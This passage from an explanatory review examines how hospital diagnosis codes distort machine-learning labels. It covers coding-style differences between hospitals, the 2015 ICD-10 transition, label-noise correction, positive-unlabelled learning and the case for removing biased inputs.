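The researchers chose seven conditions that a blood test can diagnose, such as anemia and a low platelet count. For each admission, they checked whether any test had crossed a fixed threshold and whether the record had a matching diagnosis code. The table shows the share of admissions that met the threshold for at least a mild case, and the share with a code.

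| Condition | Test result, Toronto | Test result, Stanford | Code, Toronto | Code, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 7.6% | 14.0% | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| High potassium | 5.7% | 7.5% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Low blood sugar | 6.5% | 8.9% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Low sodium | 10.4% | 22.9% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Anemia | 35.8% | 46.4% | 1.6% | 17.2% |
| Low neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) | 8.2% | 7.8% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
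| Low platelets | 11.9% | 15.6% | 0.3% | 8.7% |

Low platelets were about 1.3 times as common at Stanford as in Toronto when measured by test results, but more than 25 times as common when measured by codes. In Toronto, 2,328 admissions met the threshold for a severe shortage of platelets, but only 192 admissions overall had a code for any shortage. Even if all 192 were severe cases, more than nine in ten severe cases had no code.

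Severe neutrophil shortages were more common in Toronto than at Stanford (3.9% of admissions against 2.6%), but Stanford had more than twice the rate of codes for low neutrophils. Someone comparing the two hospitals by their codes would wrongly conclude that Stanford's patients were more vulnerable to infection.

The test results are also an imperfect standard, because Toronto ran fewer tests per day and an untested child cannot have an abnormal result. Less testing would make Toronto's illness rates look too low, but it cannot explain why so few of the cases that the tests did find have codes. On average across the hospitals, conditions and severity levels, only about 20% of admissions with the abnormal result had the code, while 98% of those without the result had no code. The lack of a code is therefore weak evidence that a child was well.

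Coding also varied within the Toronto hospital. At Stanford, units with more abnormal results generally had more codes as well, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.87 depending on the condition. In Toronto, the correlations were between 0.01 and 0.36. A model trained on Toronto's codes could learn that a condition is common on a particular ward when the staff there merely record it more thoroughly.

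Local habit probably explains part of the difference, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect because the hospitals are in countries with different versions of the ICD and different ways of paying hospitals. Guo and colleagues did not train a model on either set of codes, so the study shows how much the labels would differ but not how much accuracy a model would lose.

### The same notes, two teams of coders

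The effect of habit is easier to isolate when different coders work from the same notes. Shing and colleagues at Amazon used 110 notes from ACI-Bench, a public collection of notes on outpatient visits. Two teams had already coded these notes independently for earlier research. Both teams had the same official guidelines, and neither was coding for billing.

The researchers measured agreement on each note by dividing the number of codes that both teams entered by the number that at least one team entered. If one team chose codes A, B and C and the other chose A, B and D, they would share two codes out of four, or 50%. Agreement averaged 73% over the 110 notes.

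To find out how much of the disagreement came from mistakes, two clinical coders audited every code and marked it as defensible or not. They accepted 202 of the first team's 225 codes and 197 of the second team's 228. Without the rejected codes, agreement rose only to 77%. For one note, the teams had no code in common, yet the auditor found all four codes defensible. Both teams had coded the patient's constipation, but one used a more specific code. One team had also coded quadriplegia, and the other had coded that the patient was not vaccinated against COVID-19, so a database would show the patient's quadriplegia only if it used the first of these two records.

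Shing and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to *coding style*, meaning a consistent policy on what to code and how much evidence to require. They are probably right about much of it, but the auditors judged only the codes that a team had entered. If one team overlooked a condition that the other coded correctly, the disagreement would remain after the audit and count as style. One team was more likely to overlook conditions because it had a single coder per note, while the other had two and a procedure for settling their differences. The share due to style may therefore be noticeably smaller than the 77% figure suggests.

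Developers of automatic coding software usually have a model estimate the probability of each code given the note, p(code | note). This assumes that a note has one correct set of codes. Shing and colleagues replace this probability with p(code | note, style). The guidelines determine which codes are permissible for a note, and the coder's style determines which of those the coder picks. A prediction that differs from the official answer may be a mistake, or it may be what a competent coder with another style would have chosen.

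To use the formula, the researchers had to describe a coding style, so they wrote ten scales from 1 to 5, six for diagnoses and four for procedures. The scale for scope runs from coding only the main complaint (1) to coding every problem in the record (5). Other scales cover how readily a coder infers a diagnosis from medication or test results, how specific the codes are, and how many of the patient's other illnesses to include. For each source of data, a language model read 150 notes with their codes, scored them on the scales and averaged the scores. The researchers turned the averages into written instructions and put these before each new note. The model that did the coding, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, received no further training.

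They tested this on five datasets and scored the results with F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. As a check, they also gave the model two extreme styles, one with every scale set to 1 and the other with every scale set to 5.

| Dataset | No style | Local style | All scales at 1 | All scales at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of outpatient conversations | 44.5 | 59.1 | 35.2 | 31.0 |
| Outpatient notes from several hospitals | 28.8 | 55.2 | 51.1 | 14.4 |
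| ACI-Bench, first team | 47.7 | 69.6 | 50.7 | 27.5 |
| ACI-Bench, second team | 45.8 | 65.9 | 54.4 | 25.3 |
| MIMIC, hospital stays | 48.8 | 46.1 | 10.7 | 38.4 |

The largest gain was 26 points, on the outpatient notes from several hospitals. The coders there recorded little beyond the main complaint, and telling the model to code as little as possible on every scale, with no knowledge of the hospitals, raised the score by 22 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from one part of local style, the number of codes entered. That number still matters, because a model that lists every illness in the notes will do badly at a clinic that codes one or two.

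The comparison with no style also somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the basic prompt contained hardly any guidance. When Shing and colleagues wrote the best prompt they could without describing the local style, the average score over all five datasets rose from 41.8 to 49.5. Adding the style to either prompt brought the score to 56.2, so a better prompt alone achieves about half of the average gain. They also added style to two coding methods published by other researchers, which improved by 11 and 13 points on average.

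The scales cannot explain why the two ACI-Bench teams disagreed, because the teams' average profiles were almost identical, differing mainly in how readily they inferred a diagnosis. The large gains on those notes must therefore come from habits the teams share. Shing and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that style has more dimensions than their ten. It is also possible that some of the disagreement follows no policy.

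On MIMIC, the records from a Boston hospital, describing the local coding style to the model lowered its score by almost 3 points. Even a description based on the correct codes for each stay did not help, with a score of 47.9. The researchers suspect the problem was their style scales, which they had designed for outpatient visits with about 2 codes each. The hospital stays had more than 14, and their ratings were so close to the top of several scales that the descriptions added little information. There may also be a simpler reason, since the hospital's coders worked from the full record of each stay but the model saw only the discharge summary, and a description of style cannot supply a diagnosis that is missing from the text.

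The study also tested PLM-ICD, an older kind of model that other researchers had trained on MIMIC's notes and codes. It scored 50.1 on MIMIC, slightly better than Claude, but between 11 and 30 on the four outpatient datasets. Its scores fell partly because discharge summaries are very different from records of clinic visits. But the model had also learned to produce the long lists of codes that suit a hospital stay, and users can't change that with an instruction.

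These results make scores on coding benchmarks harder to interpret. Agreement of 73% between the two human teams corresponds to an F1 of at most about 84, so a competent team could lose 16 points or more because its coding habits differ from the other team's. Claude scored about 71 at best on the same notes, even when given a style description drawn from the correct answers. So habit explains part of a model's shortfall, but real mistakes probably explain some of it too.

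### October 2015

On October 1, 2015, the United States switched from the ninth revision of the ICD to the tenth. The number of diagnosis codes rose from about 14,000 to about 70,000, mostly because the new codes are more specific. A patient who saw the same doctor for the same disease in September and October therefore had a different code each month.

The government published tables that translate between the versions, but a table can only use what is in the old record. A much smaller recent change shows the difficulty. Until October 2026, American coders had one code for adults with a body mass index of 19.9 or less. According to Norwood's *New 2027 ICD-10 codes are out (effective Oct. 1)*, there are now two, one for 18.4 or less and one for 18.5 to 19.9. An old code doesn't show which new one a patient would have received. Both new codes can easily be translated back into the old one,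 but doing so loses the added detail.

In 2015 such problems affected most of the list at once. *Bridging the Version Gap* (Liu and Nguyen, 2026) cites an analysis in which only 24.3% of the old codes had an exact match among the new ones. Some old codes split into many, some merged, and others did both. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* describes a study of diagnoses billed to Illinois Medicaid, in which 36% of the mappings between old and new codes were ambiguous or complex.

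A developer can avoid the splitting problem by grouping each old code with all its possible successors and counting them together. If coders had simply translated their old codes into new ones, each group's total would have continued smoothly through October 2015. Nelson, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are ICD codes reliable for observational studies?* using records from the Veterans Administration, which runs nearly 1,300 hospitals and clinics for US veterans.

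*An AI Method for Assessing Coding Consistency in a Large Dataset*, an earlier account of the same work by Nelson, Yin and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers linked old and new codes wherever the official tables offered a translation, then grouped codes that were connected, directly or through other codes, into clusters. This gave 6,707 clusters, of which 687 were common enough to study. For each cluster, they trained a neural network on weekly visit counts from 2001 to September 2015. It predicted the next week's count from the previous twelve weeks' counts and 860 other quantities, such as the number of laboratory tests and prescriptions. The idea is that if veterans are still getting as much insulin and as many blood sugar tests as before, the number of diabetes visits should not suddenly change.

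Nelson and colleagues called a change abrupt if the actual count differed from the prediction by more than four times the network's usual error. In the first week after the switch, 323 of the 687 clusters (47%) changed abruptly. Over the following year, the typical cluster was still almost four times the usual error away from its prediction, so the changes can't be explained by coders needing a few weeks to get used to the new list. When they reviewed a random sample of clusters by hand, Nelson and colleagues found problematic changes in 66%, and 37% had no apparent explanation.

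The pattern also varied widely between the agency's local stations. The researchers compared each station with its own past, so differences in how common a disease is in each area cannot explain the variation. Although the stations belong to one organisation and changed to the new list on the same day, their results moved in different directions. This suggests that local habits, which no national translation table can correct, shaped how staff used the new codes.

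These figures show how unusual the changes were, not how large. Because the counts come from 2.6 billion visits, the usual error for a common diagnosis may be so small that even a modest change counts as unusual. Other research suggests that the rates for many broad categories changed little. Yoon and Chow (2017), in *Comparing chronic condition rates*, studied a million patients in the same health system and found similar rates before and after the switch for most of 34 chronic conditions. *Implementation of ICD-10 in Canada* reports that when Canada moved to the tenth revision, there were only very minor changes in the recorded illnesses that researchers commonly use to adjust for patients' health.

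The findings are compatible because the size of the break depends on how finely one sorts the patients. A count of everyone with diabetes can draw on dozens of codes and a whole year of visits, so it hardly matters which of those codes a doctor uses. The choice of code matters more when a count is based on one narrow group of codes. But even broad categories sometimes changed suddenly. The narrative review reports changes in Medicare hospital data ranging from a fall of 8.9% for irregular heartbeat to a rise of 10.9% for psychoses.

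For a model already in use, the break can be much worse. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) studied models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, six hours ahead. They could not obtain the commercial products that hospitals use, so they built their own from MIMIC data with the kinds of input that the software company Epic uses. These included vital signs, laboratory results, medication and diagnosis codes for nine conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. They trained the models on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later years.

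The results are in AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with diagnosis codes | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network without them | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
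| Logistic regression with diagnosis codes | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression without them | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

The neural network with codes performed steadily until the period that includes October 2015, and by the end it was barely better than chance. It was trained only on the old codes, so after the switch it could no longer use a patient's diagnosis of diabetes or high blood pressure. The network without codes declined much less. Its decline has other causes, and Yang and colleagues point to changes in when the hospital took samples to test for infection.

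The codes also added almost nothing when the researchers trained and tested on all years mixed together. The neural network scored 0.787 with codes and 0.783 without. A developer who ran only this test would have seen the tiny benefit but missed the danger.

But the logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted inputs, lost about 0.08 with or without the codes, so the change of version evidently did not hurt every model that used them. The experiment also shows what happens when nobody intervenes. A hospital could have translated the nine conditions into the new codes. Yoon and Chow found steady rates, which suggests that this would have worked fairly well for such broad categories. The hospital could also have retrained the model after waiting for enough patients with new codes.

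Old records can still help to train a model for the new codes. Liu and Nguyen built a coding model that reads each code's written description along with the patient's notes, so it can learn from old and new codes together. An old and a new code for the same disease have similar descriptions, even when no table lists them as equivalent. They trained the model on MIMIC notes with new codes, then added notes with old ones. Its F1 on about 18,000 rare codes rose from 8.4 to 10.7, though it still gets most of them wrong.

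This works because the task is to read notes, and doctors did not start describing diseases differently in October 2015. It does not help a model that uses only the codes, such as one that predicts future illness from a list of past diagnoses. Smaller changes every year also affect such a model. Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide* reports that the October 2026 update added 190 codes, some of them for conditions that previously had none, and removed 30. The eleventh revision of the ICD already exists, and when the United States adopts it, developers will face another break like the one in 2015.

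## What a model learns from a distorted label, and when this can be undone

Guo and colleagues found that two children's hospitals assigned diagnosis codes to very different shares of the cases revealed by their own blood tests. Suppose a developer trains a model with such codes as labels, using so many records that chance variation is negligible. For each patient, the model predicts the share of similar patients who have the code. The relationship between that share and the patient's real risk depends on three probabilities.

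Let x stand for everything the model knows about a patient, and let η(x) ("eta of x") be the chance that a patient with these characteristics has the condition. The *recording propensity*, s(x), is the chance that she has the code if she has the condition, and f(x) is the chance that she has the code if she doesn't have the condition.

Take 1,000 similar patients with η = 0.10, s = 0.6 and f = 0.02. The condition affects 100 of them, and 60 of those have the code. Of the 900 healthy patients, 18 have it too. That makes 78 codes, so the model predicts 7.8% for each patient, although the real risk is 10%. In general, the probability of a code is

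p(x) = s(x)η(x) + f(x)(1 − η(x)).

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) gives the same formula in different notation. The code is a *proxy label*, a recorded quantity that stands in for the quantity of interest. A model trained on it estimates p, even if the model's developer describes the output as η.

### When the error rates are the same for everyone

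If s and f are constants, the formula becomes p = f + (s − f)η. As long as s is greater than f, a patient with a higher η also has a higher p, so the model ranks patients correctly. Solving for η gives

η = (p − f)/(s − f).

In the example, (0.078 − 0.02)/(0.6 − 0.02) is 0.10, the real risk.

A clinic that wants to invite the 100 patients at highest risk therefore needs no correction, but a clinic that acts on the probability itself does. In Guo and colleagues' data, s averaged about 0.2 and f about 0.02. If these rates held for every patient, p could never exceed 0.2. Software set to raise an alarm at 0.5 would never raise one, and the threshold matching a real risk of 50% would be 0.11.

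For rare conditions, the correction is very sensitive to f. With s = 0.2, a prediction of 0.03 means a real risk of about 6% if f is 0.02, but almost 11% if f is 0.01.

Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) write in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* that a model can still learn where to draw the line between the sick and the healthy if label errors are random within each group of patients. Testing that model on labels with the same random errors will make it look worse than it is, because its correct predictions count as mistakes whenever the label is wrong.

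### How the ranking can reverse

The result is very different when the recording propensity varies. If nobody gets the code by mistake, then f = 0 and p = sη.

| | Real risk (η) | Recording propensity (s) | Probability of a code (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Person B | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Person A is twice as likely as person B to have the condition, but the model gives B the higher score because the condition is three times as likely to be recorded when B has it as when A does.

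Differences of that size occur in practice. *Positive and unlabeled learning from hospital administrative data* (Vogel and Cordier, 2025) cites a review of medical records from ten German hospitals. Among true sepsis cases, 61.8% had an explicit sepsis code if the patient's chart named sepsis, compared with only 7.6% if it did not. The codes for low neutrophils also rank Toronto and Stanford in the wrong order.

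The ranking can still be correct when the propensity varies. If doctors record obvious cases more reliably than doubtful ones, s rises with η, and so does their product. Menon and colleagues prove a related result that also allows for mistaken codes. They show that the ranking stays correct if the error rates depend only on a case's risk, if they are highest for borderline cases, and if missed codes do not become more common relative to mistaken ones as the risk rises.

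*Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer’s disease* describes both the harmless and the harmful kind of variation. It assumes that patients who look less like typical cases are less likely to have a diagnosis, which alone would not change how the model ranks patients. But it also lists reasons for missed diagnoses that are unrelated to how clear the case is, such as poor access to care and doctors who do not follow up complaints from patients in underrepresented groups. If the inputs distinguish these patients from others, the model learns to give them lower scores than other patients who are equally sick.

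### Why more data and ordinary tests do not help

Suppose the developer has records of 1,000 people like A and 1,000 like B. Among those like A, 200 have the condition and 60 have the code. Among those like B, 100 have the condition and 90 have the code. With a million people of each kind, the shares with the code would still be 6% and 9%, so the larger sample would only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion that people like B are more likely to have the condition.

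Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove a general limit on learning from distorted labels. It depends on ε, the share of cases whose labels give too little information about the true category or point to the wrong one. With two categories, no training method can guarantee an error rate less than ε/2 above that of the best possible model. If ε is 10%, the smallest extra error rate that a method can guarantee is 5 percentage points, however large the sample.

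They also show that ignoring the errors in the labels is close to the best strategy in the worst case. A simple classifier they trained this way on CIFAR-N, a set of images with imperfect human labels, matched or beat every earlier method. These results are less reassuring for medical codes, because the theorem assumes that the developer knows nothing about the errors and concerns only how often the model picks the right category. With s = 0.2, even a patient who certainly has the condition will probably have no code, so all such patients count towards ε.

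The error also stays hidden when the developer tests the model on new records from the same source. Suppose a clinic can invite half of the 2,000 people for a check-up.

| | Invite people like B, as the model suggests | Invite people like A |
|---|---|---|
| Share of coded cases found | 90 of 150 (60%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| Share of real cases found | 100 of 300 (33%) | 200 of 300 (67%) |

The model's choice is clearly better when judged by the codes, although it finds half as many sick people. The model's AUROC is about 0.55 against the codes and 0.40 against the truth, where 0.5 is chance. It is worse than chance at finding the condition, but a developer who had only the codes would conclude that it was slightly better than chance. Petersen and colleagues likewise warn that developers cannot detect systematic errors in the labels if the test set contains the same errors.

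Tests of fairness have the same weakness. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) gives the example of a company that trains a model to filter job candidates, using performance reviews as the label. If managers give some groups unfairly low reviews, the model can reproduce that bias and still pass a fairness test based on the same reviews.

### Several categories

A coder usually chooses among many codes. Suppose each patient has exactly one condition and receives exactly one code. Let T be a matrix whose entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that a patient with condition j receives code i. If ηⱼ is the probability that a patient has condition j, the probability of code i is the sum of Tᵢⱼηⱼ over all conditions j. Writing the code probabilities as a vector p and the condition probabilities as a vector η gives p = Tη. If T has an inverse, the condition probabilities can be recovered as η = T⁻¹p.

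The earlier formula is the case with two categories. The columns of T are then (s, 1 − s) and (f, 1 − f), and its determinant is s − f, which is the denominator in the formula for η. T has an inverse only if this determinant is not zero. When s equals f, sick and healthy people are equally likely to have the code, so the code gives no information about who is sick.

With more categories, some distinctions can disappear while others survive. In this invented example, staff have the same habits for viral and bacterial pneumonia.

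| Code entered | Viral pneumonia | Bacterial pneumonia | Bronchitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral pneumonia | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Bronchitis | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Because the first two columns are identical, T has no inverse. Suppose a patient's probabilities of receiving the three codes are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55. Her probability of having pneumonia is then 0.5, but this could be divided between viral and bacterial pneumonia in any proportion, including all viral or all bacterial. A developer cannot determine the split from any amount of data with these codes, and can at best merge the two conditions into one category.

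Some official rules deliberately give different kinds of cases the same code, such as the American rule on high blood pressure with heart failure and the federal courts' use of code 890 for unrelated statutes. A developer would need other information, such as the doctor's notes or the legal complaint, to tell these cases apart.

### Estimating the error rates

The corrections require s and f, or the whole matrix T, and the most direct way to estimate them is to check a sample. Experts could examine some patients with the code and some without, and count the errors in each group. This is expensive for rare conditions. If 1% of people have a disease and 30% of them have the code, reviewing 1,000 people without the code will find only about seven missed cases. An estimate of s based on seven cases is rough, and if s differs between hospitals, each hospital needs its own sample. The experts also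 need better evidence than the coder had, because a chart review can find diagnoses that the coder left out but not diseases that no doctor diagnosed.

Some methods estimate T from the codes alone. If a developer had a group of patients who certainly had viral pneumonia, the share of the group with each code would give the first column of T. The usual method picks the patient with the highest predicted probability of the viral code, treats her as a certain case and uses the model's predicted probabilities for her as the column. A poor prediction for this one patient can ruin the estimate. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) therefore select a group of patients among whom the viral code is as common as possible, then count the codes in that group.

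They prove an upper bound on the method's error. The bound is larger when two conditions have similar coding probabilities, because it contains a factor of 2 divided by a gap. For viral pneumonia, the gap is the probability of the viral code for patients who have it, minus the highest probability of that code for any other condition. Suppose 1% of the selected patients do not have viral pneumonia. If the gap is 0.5, this adds at most 0.04 to the error in each coding probability. If the gap is 0.02, the bound is uninformative, because it allows an error of 1 and a probability can't be off by more than that.

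De Juan and colleagues also assume that the coding probabilities depend only on the condition. If one hospital codes much more thoroughly than the rest, the patients with the highest probability of a code will mostly be from there. The developer would then estimate that hospital's coding probability and apply it to every hospital. In the example of A and B, the developer would divide both predictions by 0.9, which leaves them in the wrong order.

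Letting the matrix vary from patient to patient would be more realistic, but then many different matrices fit the same codes. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, address this by assuming that similar cases have similar matrices. They justify the assumption with image labelling, where people are likely to make the same mistake on two blurry images of the same kind. The assumption is riskier for medical records, because two hospitals may code almost identical patients differently.

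Another solution is to collect more labels for each case. *InstanT* (2023) gives a theorem under which three noisy labels per case are enough to determine that case's matrix, and fewer are not. Each label's matrix must have an inverse, so more labels would not separate the two kinds of pneumonia above. Normally, only one coder labels a hospital record. Hiring two more would help less than the theorem implies, because all three would read the same notes and miss whatever the doctor left out.

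### When only the codes that are present can be trusted

Developers can simplify the problem by assuming that f = 0. They then trust every code but draw no conclusion from a missing one. This approach is called *positive-unlabelled learning* because the data consist of known positive cases and a large unlabelled group of both sick and healthy people. It suits conditions that staff rarely record without good reason, such as self-harm. It works less well for German hypertension codes, if doctors enter them for borderline patients, and for pneumonia codes from American hospitals, where coders must record a "probable" diagnosis as if it were confirmed.

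In the simplest version, the recording propensity is a constant, c, so the developer divides every prediction by c. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, object that a diagnosis can enter a record only if the patient sees a doctor, and that whether she does depends on how severe her symptoms are and on her social and economic position. They let the propensity vary and give coded patients different weights in training. If the propensity is 0.25 for a certain kind of patient, each coded patient of that kind represents four who have the disease. The training procedure counts her as four positive examples and subtracts three negative ones, to cancel out the three uncoded patients it wrongly counted as healthy.

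Applied to the 2,000 people in the earlier example, this correction recovers the true number of cases in each group. The 60 coded people like A count as 60/0.3 = 200 cases, and the 90 like B as 90/0.9 = 100. A developer who used one constant for everybody would choose 0.5, since 150 of the 300 real cases have codes. The corrected risks would then be 12% for A and 18% for B. The total would still be right, at 300 cases, but B would wrongly rank above A, so a correct estimate of how common a disease is does not show that a model has found the right people.

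The weights are accurate only if the propensities are, and a developer can't work out the propensities from the codes alone. If 6% of a group have a code, perhaps 6% are sick and all of them were coded, or 20% are sick and 30% of those were coded, or 60% are sick and 10% of those were coded. Bekker and colleagues show that a developer can choose between such explanations by making extra assumptions. One is that the propensity depends on only some of the inputs, for instance on the hospital but not on the symptoms. The developer can then treat s as constant within each hospital. If every hospital also has some patients whose symptoms make the disease certain, the hospital's s is the share of those patients who have a code.

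A developer can instead make an assumption about the shape of η and s. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) show in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* that the codes are enough to determine η and s, up to swapping the two, if both follow a logistic curve, a standard S-shaped formula for probabilities, with different parameters. Since p is the product of the two curves, swapping them leaves p unchanged, so the developer still needs outside knowledge to tell which is the risk and which is the propensity. Developers also rarely have reason to think that coding habits follow a logistic curve.

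Vogel and Cordier used positive-unlabelled learning to look for uncoded sepsis in Swiss hospital data from 2017 to 2019. They combined all 63,434 cases with an explicit sepsis code and a random 250,000 without one. The models learned mainly from the cost of each stay, split into 71 categories such as drugs, laboratory work and intensive care, because hospitals treat the symptoms of sepsis even when nobody records it. They conclude that one of their models could identify uncoded cases effectively.

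They assume that a sepsis case's chance of being coded does not depend on its cost, because coders do not use cost data. But the two can still be related, since the sickest patients cost the most and their charts are probably also the most likely to name sepsis. The model may therefore be good at finding uncoded patients who resemble the severe, coded ones but miss milder cases.

Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans’ Electronic Health Records*, estimated that 10.46% of 1,329,120 US veterans had harmed themselves at some time, while 1.85% had a code for self-harm. Because staff may code a poisoning more or less reliably than a cut, the method sorts the coded cases into subtypes and assumes that the probability of a case being coded is constant only within each subtype. They checked their estimate against patients' charts.

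Kumar and colleagues then read the charts of 97 veterans without a code, one from each percentage step of predicted probability between 1% and 97%. If the predictions had been right, about 48 of these charts would have mentioned self-harm, but only 39 did. They adjusted the predictions to match the charts, which lowered the estimate to 7.91%. By this estimate, the codes cover 23.4% of the veterans whose records document self-harm (95% confidence interval about 18% to 32%).

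The codes almost certainly miss many cases, since the reviewers found 39 in only 97 charts. The exact rate is much less certain. The average predicted probability among veterans without a code was below 9%, so most of them must be near the bottom of the scale, where the researchers read only a few charts. A small error in the rate for that group would change the total considerably. The estimate also leaves out self-harm that no clinician wrote down.

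### Why extra inputs can make a model worse

A developer who can't estimate the propensity can instead remove the inputs that reveal it. Suppose A and B have the same symptoms, and hospital is the only input that distinguishes them. Without that input, both would get a score of 0.075 if the two kinds of patient were equally common. Giving them the same score is still wrong, but it is better than ranking them in the wrong order.

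This goes against the usual advice to give a model all the available data and let it work out what is useful. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, examine when the advice fails. They compare a full model with a simple one that lacks some of the inputs, both trained on the proxy label, and measure the average squared error of each against the truth. The difference is

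error of the full model − error of the simple model = G − 2C.

Here G is how much the extra inputs reduce the unexplained variance of the proxy, and it is never negative. C is the average covariance between the full model's predictions and the truth among people who are alike in the other inputs. It is positive if the extra inputs move the predictions in the right direction. The full model is worse than the simple model if C is less than half of G. This is always the case when C is zero or negative, unless the two models make the same predictions.

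When the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, C equals G, the extra inputs reduce the error by G, and the usual advice is correct. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a simpler rule for a single extra input with a straight-line effect on the prediction. The developer should leave the input out if, among people who are alike in the other inputs, it is related to the proxy in one direction and to the truth in the other, or is related to the proxy but not to the truth.

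Their main example is a model that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two men were each arrested twice last year. The first lives where police make an arrest for half of all offences, and the second where they make one for a tenth. The first man has probably committed about 4 offences and the second about 20. People with unusually low or high numbers tend to move back towards the average, so suppose the two men commit 7 and 15 offences next year. The first can then expect 3.5 arrests and the second 1.5. A model given each man's neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first, even though he will commit fewer than half as many offences as the second. Without the neighbourhood, the model would predict the same number of arrests for both.

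Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The simple model used age and the number of earlier arrests, and the full model also used whether the arrest occurred in a heavily policed area. The data don't include real offending, so the researchers simulated it under various assumptions about its relationship to the neighbourhood. The simple model was better when people in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of arrests, and the full model was better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The study therefore does not show whether a real model should use the neighbourhood, because that depends on unrecorded offences.

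The health example has a measure of the outcome itself. Hospitals use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care, and some of it predicts future medical costs as a proxy for need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained a full model with 150 inputs and a simple one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic details. They counted how many of the chosen patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. However many places the programme had, the simple model selected more of these patients and more Black patients. This is stronger evidence than the arrest simulation, although the public data are a synthetic version of the original records. The researchers removed all 22 inputs together, so the result doesn't show which of them made the full model worse.

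The rule is hard to apply because it depends partly on the true outcome, which the developer usually cannot observe. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of people, or simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, propose choosing what to keep instead of what to remove. They used 1,112 master's applications that admissions staff had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth, then created biased labels by raising the men's scores and lowering the women's by up to 2.5 points on average.

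One kind of model used a general numerical summary of each application's text. Gender could be predicted almost perfectly from these summaries, even without a field for it (AUROC 0.996). After the researchers removed names, pronouns and similar clues, the AUROC was still 0.81. When the labels were most biased, the model based on the full summaries put almost no women in the top fifth. Another model used only scores that a language model gave each application on 396 relevant criteria, which admissions staff had helped to write. This model showed almost no gender bias. It was less accurate than the others at predicting the biased labels but the most accurate at predicting the original scores, as one would expect from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theory.

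The test favoured the method because the bias depended only on gender, which was not on the list. When Isley and colleagues instead simulated a bias towards applicants with degrees in economics, business or engineering, which the list did include, the quality of the chosen group fell as the bias grew. Medical records often pose this harder problem. The number of past visits is a reasonable sign of illness, but people who see doctors more often also have more chances to receive a code. Dropping this input loses real information about risk, while keeping it lets the recording propensity affect the model's predictions again.

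Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, also found that biased labels did far more harm when the inputs revealed who belonged to the disadvantaged group. They took seven other datasets, on subjects such as income, credit and skin disease, and changed some of the group's positive labels to negative, leaving the test data unchanged so that they could measure the effect. The combination of biased labels and revealing inputs mattered more than having few examples from the group.

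Removing an input such as race can also be a mistake. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied a model that predicts colorectal cancer partly from family history, which was recorded more accurately for some races than for others. Adding race improved the predictions and raised the share of Black participants in the high-risk group. The error was in an input, and a model given a patient's race can adjust how much weight it gives to family history. If the records had also missed more cancers in one group, including race would have led the model to underestimate that group's risk.

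## Models trained to predict recorded diagnoses and costs

To measure how much a distorted label harms a model, researchers need to identify who has the condition without relying on the codes. Laboratory results are the obvious choice, but hospitals have them only for patients whose doctors ordered a test. Whitlock, Leroy and colleagues (2024), in *ICD Codes are Insufficient to Create Datasets for Machine Learning*, selected patients from All of Us, a US research database, both by code and by laboratory result. They found 811 people with a code for Valley fever, a fungal infection, and 619 with a positive blood test for it, but only 24 with both. For heart attacks, 14,875 people had the code, 23,598 had laboratory evidence and 6,531 had both. The two methods would therefore give a developer largely different positive examples. The groups also differed in demographics and symptoms.

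These counts do not show which group is closer to the truth. Someone with a code but no positive test may have been tested at a hospital whose results are not in the database, and other illnesses can raise the blood markers of a heart attack. The results also depend on which patients doctors chose to test, as they did in Guo and colleagues' comparison of two children's hospitals.

UK Biobank avoids the problem because it took blood from every volunteer who joined between 2006 and 2010 and measured the same substances in each sample, whether or not a doctor had ordered the test. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, used these measurements to find people with signs of a disease but no record of it. They then trained models on the records and on the blood tests, and compared how many such people each model found.

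### Blood tests that no doctor ordered

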